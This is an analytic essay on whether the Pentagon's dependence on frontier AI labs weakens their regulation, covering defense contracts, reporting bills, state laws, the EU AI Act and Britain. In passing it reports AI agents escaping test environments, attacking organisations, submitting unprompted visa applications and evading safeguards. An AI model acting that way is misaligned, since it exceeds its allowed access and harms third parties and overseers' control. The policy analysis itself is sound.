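GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because officials had seen what the model could do before it went on sale. Their findings are not public. They may have asked for a limited release because of a test result, or because they were nervous two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Either way, they could not have asked in time if they had first heard of the model at its launch.

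OpenAI acted first on Astra. On August 7 it said its own tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and it would slow the model's development, as its internal safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also promised to work with government agencies on testing. The day before the launch, Altman called the federal review a "productive process", as Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, describes internal and external tests but mentions no government finding. Officials may well have suggested changes in private, but on the public record, OpenAI slowed Astra under its own policy, which it could rewrite.

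No government test is publicly known to have led to a binding rule. One reason is that Congress, which would have to pass any general safety law, may never see the results. In its letter, the coalition asked for the framework to be published partly so that lawmakers could use it as they worked on such a law. CAISI's public reports might also have helped lawmakers before officials paused them. A few people in the executive branch may now understand frontier models much better than they did in 2024 without Congress having learned anything as a result.

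CAISI's testers examine the labs' products, which the Pentagon did not do with AT&T's network. Their access did not depend on government purchases, since CAISI signed its first agreements 11 months before the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts. Labs may cooperate partly because they want federal business. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts. But Anthropic kept working with CAISI under its agreement after the Pentagon blacklisted the company and it lost its Pentagon business. A law could require every lab to cooperate with testing, whether or not it sold anything to the government.

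## Safety rules written into defense contracts

No federal law requires frontier labs to cooperate with government testing, but the Pentagon can set conditions for its own suppliers without one. Some people think it is a large enough buyer that it could obtain by contract what Congress has not passed. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* makes this case for military AI. A contract can influence how a company designs a weapon, whereas a legal review judges whether soldiers may use it. The Pentagon has tried setting such conditions before, for cybersecurity.

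### Cybersecurity rules for contractors

In 2013 the Pentagon began adding a cybersecurity clause to its contracts. Under a later version, companies that handled sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017 and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A company in effect vouched for its own compliance by signing a contract, and the Pentagon rarely checked.

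In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general checked some contractors and found that they did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. That year the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require an outside assessor to certify a company before it could win certain contracts.

Contractors, especially small ones, complained about the cost. The first version, published in January 2020, had five levels and required outside certification for everyone. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let companies with the least sensitive information keep assessing themselves. It estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would still cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, including related paperwork. That estimate excluded the cost of the security measures themselves,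 which contractors were already supposed to have.

The Pentagon began putting the certification requirement in contracts in November 2025 and plans to finish phasing it in in November 2028, 15 years after the first clause. Contractors still worry about the cost, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed grants to help small businesses and newcomers pay for middle-level certification. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the Pentagon lacked an adequate process for making sure that certification assessors had met the conditions for authorisation.

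A contractor that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its loss plus penalties. In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142 (missing requirements can push it below zero), but MORSECORP took almost a year to correct its report and had received a subpoena by the time it did.

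The law also lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Aerojet Rocketdyne, one of only two American makers of large solid rocket motors, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former cybersecurity director. The Justice Department had declined to take over the case, so it went ahead only because he could pursue it himself. The company paid a penalty even though the Pentagon could hardly replace it, and it continued to supply the military with rocket motors.

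CMMC shows that the Pentagon can impose binding security duties on tens of thousands of companies, although Congress has never passed a general cybersecurity law for business. It also shows that a written requirement may achieve little until somebody checks compliance. Writing such rules for AI would probably be harder, because the Pentagon took its 110 cybersecurity requirements from an existing government standard, whereas labs and officials still disagree about what counts as a serious bypass of a model's safeguards. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) looked for lessons in the cybersecurity rules soon after President Biden's budget office, acting under an executive order that Trump later revoked, told agencies to put minimum AI risk standards into contracts.

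### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon collect safety information from its largest AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the 18-page bill. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon about, among other things:

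- their security policies and measures for their models;
- who has access to the model weights and to training;
- suspected serious incidents, and any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage involving their data or models;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, took autonomous actions that nobody had prompted, or otherwise behaved in a concerning way.

Each company would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

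Banks mainly wants to stop spies, and on Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* he raised concerns about Chinese nationals working in the labs. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The duty to report a model's own misbehavior covers much more than espionage and would have been relevant to the summer's incidents at OpenAI.

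The seven-day deadline gives companies some leeway because it runs only from when they learn that a problem is material. In the case of the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, the bill would have led to an earlier report only if the company had noticed them sooner and recognised them as material.

The $100 million threshold also affects which labs are covered. If the $200 million ceilings of the 2025 contracts count, all four labs are above it, but if only money actually spent counts, a lab could stay below it for a long time. A lab whose model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir, may not hold a large contract of its own. Senator Gillibrand's earlier bill, from June, covered more companies. It already had the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines, according to her office, and its text defined a covered contractor as any company providing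 a frontier model to the Pentagon under a contract "or other agreement", with no minimum value.

The October bill has a counterpart in the U.S. Senate's annual defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Armed Services Committee approved in June. The relevant section is headed "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". In the House, Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a much weaker version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in which he asks the Pentagon to issue guidance on insider threats but specifies that no contractor has to follow it.

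A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents. The law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that it was unclear who would have to report to the programme. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have AI companies report to the Commerce Department whether or not they sell to the military, according to PYMNTS.

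| Proposal | Companies covered | What they would have to do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Those with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Report within 72 hours or seven days; certify every 90 days | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Section 1634 of the Senate defense bill | Large AI contractors | Report on insider threats; guidance is voluntary | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
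| Jackson amendment | Contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the Pentagon | Nothing | Offered in June 2026 |
| Section 1501 of the House draft | Unclear | Unclear | Committee draft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | AI companies in general | Report certain dangerous incidents within seven days | Introduced in the House |

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers were already working to reconcile the two.

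These proposals suggest that selling to the military can make a lab easier to regulate. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a senator who wants a rule for Pentagon suppliers can regularly try to attach one. The previous year's law already required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, tampering and incident reporting, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Concern about Chinese spies can also persuade legislators to support these rules when they would not vote for general AI regulation.

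But the bill is weak evidence that a buyer can act in place of a legislature, because here the legislature would be instructing the buyer. The Pentagon could already have asked for 72-hour reports in its own contracts. The bill is also mild in the worked example's terms, because it would require only paperwork and prompt disclosure, and a company could comply without delaying a release or adding safeguards.

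### What the labs' contracts contain

In September 2026 the news organisation The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained by suing the Pentagon. Its article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), covers the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Officials had blacked out large parts of the documents.

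Under all four agreements, the labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon may give them test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its adoption plans. Engineers and policy experts from the labs also take part in simulated crises with Pentagon staff.

The closest thing to a safety term is a requirement for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs predict dangers that their future models might pose. According to the contracts, this should help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise and reduce the risks. The requirement supports the view that the government learns about labs' products by buying from them, and the Pentagon apparently had nothing like it when it bought from AT&T. But the forecasts come from the labs themselves, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief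 scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favored risks that suited the companies.

OpenAI agreed to work on classified networks on February 27. An amendment to its contract dated that day lets the company place engineers with military commands to help them use its system. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which officials blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

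Another document points toward weaker safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports a clause that describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract and then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

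Even if OpenAI is right about the final text, the Pentagon asked for a model that refused less often. A military model may need to refuse less than a public chatbot, since planning air strikes is ordinary work for an air force. Still, the Pentagon was using a contract to seek fewer safeguards, as it also did when it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses.

The public cannot tell from these documents how much protection the contracts provide, because the most relevant passages are secret. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology "at breakneck speed" and that military AI without oversight could endanger lives and civil liberties.

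### The limits of regulation by contract

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, thinks contracts are the wrong place to set safety rules for military AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it lacks the public debate, accountability and permanence of a law. A contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they both agree. For example, after OpenAI's deal provoked a backlash, Sam Altman announced new terms on surveillance on social media within days.

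Whether a standard safety clause applies to a lab also depends on the type of agreement. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and dispute procedures. The Pentagon's 2025 award to Anthropic was instead an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside that rulebook. Congress created this route to help agencies work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. These agreements contain only the protections the two sides negotiate, so a safety clause that the Pentagon wrote for all its contracts would not automatically apply to a lab with this kind of agreement.

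Tillipman also doubts that a supplier can enforce its terms against the government. Under an ordinary contract, a company that objects to what an agency is doing usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. It may be able to cancel, but by then the forbidden use has already happened. The terms can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's amended terms bar the military from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. If analysts searching for foreign spies also collect information about Americans, OpenAI and the military could disagree about whether that was intentional.

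These last problems, which arise when a company tries to restrain the government, matter less when the government wants to restrain a company. An agency can normally order changes to a contract or cancel it for its own convenience, and it can withhold the next one. A contract therefore works better for imposing safety duties on a lab than for enforcing the lab's usage restrictions.

The buyer has to want those duties, though, and the Pentagon has mostly wanted speed. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon used its January 2026 AI strategy to tell officials to use models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, and judged moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that officials are gaining power to waive requirements while the Pentagon loses the purchasing staff needed to use that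 power well. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that a defense bill would weaken the testing that shows whether products do what contractors promise.

The Senate's 2026 defense bill partly pushes the other way. It would require the Pentagon to test AI routinely throughout its use and ensure that people can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also includes a section on biosecurity requirements for the AI models the Pentagon buys, while the NSA's cyber benchmark leaves out biological risks. Another section would put more models on GenAI.mil, which could make each supplier easier to replace and make threats to drop a supplier more believable.

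A supplier can also refuse defense work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warns that a proposal to restrict share buybacks and dividends could force companies to leave defense work entirely. This prediction comes from a business lobby and concerns a financial rule, but a frontier lab could plausibly leave over a costly safety rule, since its Pentagon contract brings in so little of its revenue. If a law covered every lab, a lab could not escape it by giving up its defense contract.

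Rules for suppliers can also miss the labs that most need them. While the Pentagon excludes Anthropic, a new contract rule would have little effect on the company whose Mythos model led the White House to take testing seriously. Another Lawfare article argued that limits on the military's use of AI can outlast a change of supplier or president only if they are set by legislation. Safety rules for the labs also need legislation to survive such changes.

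### Whether one standard spreads to every product

Supporters of contract rules can reasonably answer some of these objections by pointing out that a company may find it simpler to make one safe product than two different ones, in which case a rule for the Pentagon also protects everyone else. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* proposes that large buyers include safety criteria in their purchasing to help spread common standards across markets. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* says that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

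There is some evidence for such an effect in other industries. In 2014 the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that when Californian cities adopted green standards for their own buildings, private developers there also used them more. Local architects and builders seem to have learned the standards for public work and then offered them to other clients. The study of corporate environmental policies discussed earlier also attributes better conduct by suppliers to government purchasing.

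The labs' record so far suggests that safety rules in defense contracts may not carry over to commercial products. Anthropic gave national security customers a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. OpenAI's contract documents refer to "Mission Models". Microsoft sells the government a separate cloud package, and it stopped using engineers in China on government systems. Contractors preparing for CMMC often move military information onto a separate, better-protected network so that the rest of the business doesn't have to meet the standard.

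A lab can fairly easily keep safeguards required by a defense contract out of its commercial products. It can train extra behavior into one version of a model, or filter that version differently, without changing what other customers get. If a safeguard annoyed commercial users, the lab would have a good reason to confine it to the Pentagon's version.

Some protections are much harder to limit to military models. A lab's government and commercial models often come from the same original training run, so a theft of those weights would compromise both. If the Pentagon required the lab to vet employees with access to the weights, everyone else would benefit too. They would also benefit from a duty to report a model that escapes from a test, since the escape may happen before the lab has made a separate government version. The Banks-Gillibrand bill concentrates on such problems, so its rules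 are more likely to help people outside the military than a rule about how the finished product answers questions.

Contract terms that loosen limits on AI have already begun to spread within the government. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration proposed extending the "any lawful" purpose requirement to civilian agencies' purchases. Its draft clause would forbid an AI system from refusing a request because of the supplier's policies. Other agencies may copy the Pentagon's terms whether those terms add or remove safeguards.

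## Rules made outside Washington: US states, the European Union and Britain

If relying on frontier labs for defense makes a government reluctant to regulate them, governments that rely on them less should regulate them more. American states don't fight wars or run foreign spy agencies. The European Union writes AI rules for its 27 member countries but leaves defense to them. Britain is a less clear test, because its forces and intelligence agencies use a lot of American technology but its government came to office promising legally binding rules for the labs.

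California, New York and the EU have passed safety laws for frontier models, while the US Congress and the British Parliament have not. This pattern fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the state laws are mild and these governments differ in many ways besides what their armed forces buy.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports and a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

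The largest companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using models internally, according to the bill digest that CalMatters reproduces. This is useful because models can do harm without being released. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the company's Hugging Face break-in.

California does not approve releases, though, and a lab largely sets its own safety thresholds. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a stricter bill that would have required labs to keep the ability to shut down their models.

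New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The legislature's version had barred labs from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amendments removed the ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

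The final act still goes further than California's in some ways. Labs will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most. An office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will evaluate the largest developers, and the department can write further rules. All this begins on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

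Newsom and Hochul each rejected a stricter bill and accepted a weaker one, though neither depended on the labs for defense. Evidently, a government can choose to regulate labs lightly even when it has no military supplier to protect.

The laws that survived are also a poor test of the supplier theory. A duty to publish documents gives a lab very little reason to slow or withdraw its work for the military, so even a heavily dependent Pentagon could have accepted SB 53. The law also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not cover most military uses of a model.

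### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a harder test because it could cost a Pentagon supplier money and perhaps force it to change how it runs experiments. The state sued the company, a large employer with headquarters in San Francisco, on November 16, 2026 over the summer's agent incidents. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

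By then the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents and testimony but had not brought a case. The difference in speed fits the critics' theory, but it also has more ordinary explanations. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and suing an unpopular technology company rarely hurts them with voters. A complaint is also only the start of a case, and nobody yet knows whether a court will order OpenAI to do anything.

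The Republican attorneys general who told OpenAI in the summer to preserve its records are perhaps a more informative example. They belong to the president's party, so a partisan dislike of regulation can't easily explain why they moved faster than Washington. Alabama's attorney general, who followed up with a subpoena, represents a state whose economy depends heavily on missiles and military bases. But Alabama doesn't need OpenAI's models to defend itself, and a state gives up very little by sending a letter or a subpoena.

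### The attempts to override state law

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. It matters to the supplier theory because it would move decisions about the labs from state governments, which buy no military AI, to the federal government, which buys the most. If the Pentagon wanted to shield its suppliers from state rules, it would probably push for pre-emption.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

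OpenAI and Google had already sought relief from state AI laws in March, when the White House asked for advice on its AI action plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that "policy decisions" would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" (both quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). OpenAI argued that burdensome state laws could benefit China and proposed relief from them for labs that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Google asked Washington to pre-empt state laws on frontier models with a national framework focused on protecting national security.

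Google already sold cloud services to the Pentagon, and OpenAI had a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. But the Pentagon's large contracts for frontier AI were still months away. The companies warned about losing to China, not about interrupted deliveries to the armed forces, and any large American AI developer could have made the same argument.

The Pentagon does not appear to have taken a public side. No defense or intelligence agency is known to have written to Congress asking it to override state AI laws, or to have sent anything like the letter Charles Wilson signed for AT&T. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 also relied mainly on civilian agencies, directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it found too onerous. The aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 discordant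 ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

The Pentagon's silence is weak evidence that it was neutral. The White House already wanted pre-emption, so defense officials had nobody in the administration to persuade. In the Bell cases, defense officials wrote letters because the Justice Department disagreed with them.

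Republican lawmakers had tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered using the annual defense bill to do this, then dropped the idea in December. The bill attracted them for the same reason it suits Senators Banks and Gillibrand's reporting rules. A provision's presence in a defense bill is weak evidence of whether the military wants it.

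In 2026 the proposals changed character.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | What would replace them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws that federal officials consider too burdensome | Nothing yet, though it called for legislation | In effect, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
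| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Federal rules for frontier labs | Led to a revised bill in July |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Federal versions of all three, plus emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

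The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the state laws the draft would have displaced had no obvious connection with defense. One California law, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

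Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter than the state laws it would override. Large developers would have to undergo an independent audit every year, and the largest would also have to retain an outside verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026). A single violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost a lab $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

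The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 on a final one. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had found the basis lacking in its June export order. If the lab asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the suspension.

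An order like that could take a model away from the military, so a military that depended on the model would have more reason to fight it than anything in SB 53. The Commerce Department would be the only federal body able to restrict a model on those grounds. The Pentagon has no known public position on the bill. Like SB 53, the bill excludes lawful federal activity, which would exempt the military's own conduct but not necessarily that of its suppliers.

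Under pre-emption, state attorneys general could still opt in to enforce the federal rules. Officials who buy no military AI could therefore sue a Pentagon supplier, but states could not write tougher rules of the same kind. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, says in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that he prefers uniform standards to separate state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the pre-emption clause and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

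In 2025 the labs cited national security as a reason for fewer rules, but by June 2026 others were citing it as a reason for more. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the Fable 5 shutdown showed the need to deal with the security risks of advanced models openly and on a sound legal basis. The group called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed it in that form because it considered the pre-emption too broad and the federal powers too weak.

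Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but expected no quick result.

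### The European Union

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, whose governments guard that power closely. The EU can therefore regulate labs without regulating how the French army uses their models. A lab that sells the same model to businesses must still follow the Act's rules for it.

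It also means the regulator and the buyer are in different governments. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, does not answer to any defense minister. The separation is stronger than it was between the Justice Department and the Pentagon during the Bell cases, when one president oversaw both and could have overruled the Justice Department's lawyers.

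Under the Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, seven and a half times the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract.

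In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

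The Commission may lack the power to act on these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that a lab might still have failed in its duty to assess risks during internal research.

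The European Commission has so far treated the Pentagon's supplier and the lab the Pentagon excluded the same way, and has fined neither. But it has less to lose than Washington from strict regulation, because most of the cost would fall on American companies.

European governments were much more protective of their own AI labs. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the models behind general-purpose AI with codes of conduct. At the time, France had high hopes for the start-up Mistral, and Germany for another start-up, Aleph Alpha. The EU eventually adopted binding rules, but the episode is fairly direct evidence that a promising domestic lab can make a government lenient.

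Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when OpenAI's policy still banned military use and hardly any government relied on a frontier lab for defense. Because of this timing, too, Europe's lack of military dependence on these labs can't explain why it regulated first.

### Britain

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea more vaguely. Ministers had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

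Meanwhile Britain was working more closely with the labs. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. A memorandum with OpenAI in July listed defense and security among the areas where the two would look for uses for AI. Britain's intelligence agencies had reportedly chosen Amazon in 2021 to host classified material. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military planning and targeting.

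The British case seems to be weak evidence that defense ties discourage regulation, although a critic could say the government dropped its safety rule while tying itself to the companies the rule would bind. Amazon's and Palantir's contracts are for cloud services and data analysis, and it isn't clear how much British forces rely on frontier models themselves. The memoranda don't oblige anyone to buy anything. The timing doesn't support the critic's view either, since press reports of a delay date from February 2025, five months before the agreement with OpenAI that mentioned defense.

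Those reports attributed the delay to ministers' wish to align with the Trump administration. Economic hopes also mattered, since Britain wanted American investment in data centres and is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs. The government might have made the same choice even if it had no military need for AI.

Britain has put more effort into testing than into law. Its AI Security Institute examines models from the leading labs and publishes much of what it finds. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined. In July 2026 it and the US testing centre CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their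 safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

Britain published that result, which was unflattering to American labs, while it was courting them. This counts against the idea that officials stay quiet to keep a supplier's goodwill. But the institute cannot compel a lab to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. It depends on the labs for access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them regardless of what the Ministry of Defence buys. That access also depends partly on Washington. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers.

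### Buying frontier AI from abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that countries without a frontier lab depend on a foreign firm and the foreign government that regulates it, and control neither. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly could not use them and had no remedy under their contracts, even though their governments had done nothing to provoke the restriction.

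Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier models to become part of national cyber defense, which would make suddenly losing access to them much more serious than it was in June. They don't think the danger is immediate, because ordinary security failings still account for most successful attacks. Most countries cannot easily build their own models. The cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, open models that a country can run on its own machines, shared regional projects and better basic security.

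Their paper is about security, but the argument also matters for regulation. In the worked example, s is the chance that a supplier slows its work or withdraws because of a rule. A country that buys from abroad has to add the chance that the supplier's government retaliates. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the Trump administration pressing allies to regulate less. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the summit's declaration.

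A government can depend on a lab in this way without a defense contract. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI had no significant military business then. He backed away from the threat within days, and the EU passed the Act anyway. The EU could risk ignoring the threat because a market of about 450 million people is hard for a lab to abandon. Britain, with about 70 million, would have to be more careful. Market size may therefore explain as much of the difference between them as military purchases do.

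### Weighing the rival explanations

Competition with China is probably the strongest rival explanation for federal reluctance. It was an effective argument against regulation before the labs had large military contracts. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article written before the 2024 election, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that policymakers who favored regulation changed their tone once he brought up China. It adds that industry advocates widely used economic arguments against SB 1047 in California, and that national security seemed especially potent in Washington. That would explain a gap between the states and the federal government without any reference to defense purchases, since governors aren't held responsible for military competition with China. But the administration became more interested in testing models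 in 2026, even though the rivalry had not eased.

Ideology explains some policy changes that the labs' role as defense suppliers cannot. President Biden required labs to share safety test results and President Trump scrapped the requirement, although agencies were using the labs' models under both. But ideology doesn't explain why the British party that had promised regulation put it off after winning a large majority, or why the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws.

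Some of the money spent on AI politics has no connection with the Pentagon. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta spent more than $85 million campaigning against AI regulation through the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called such rules "pro-China legislation". In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

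Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when its models were already on classified networks, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Two Pentagon suppliers, or at least their leaders, were funding opposite policies, so selling to the military doesn't determine what regulation a lab wants.

The location of headquarters and jobs only partly explains governments' willingness to regulate. It fits the French and German efforts of 2023 and maybe Newsom's veto, but California has far more of the industry than any other state and still regulated it first. Having the labs nearby gives a state more to lose, but it also gives lawmakers local experts and a stronger legal claim over the companies.

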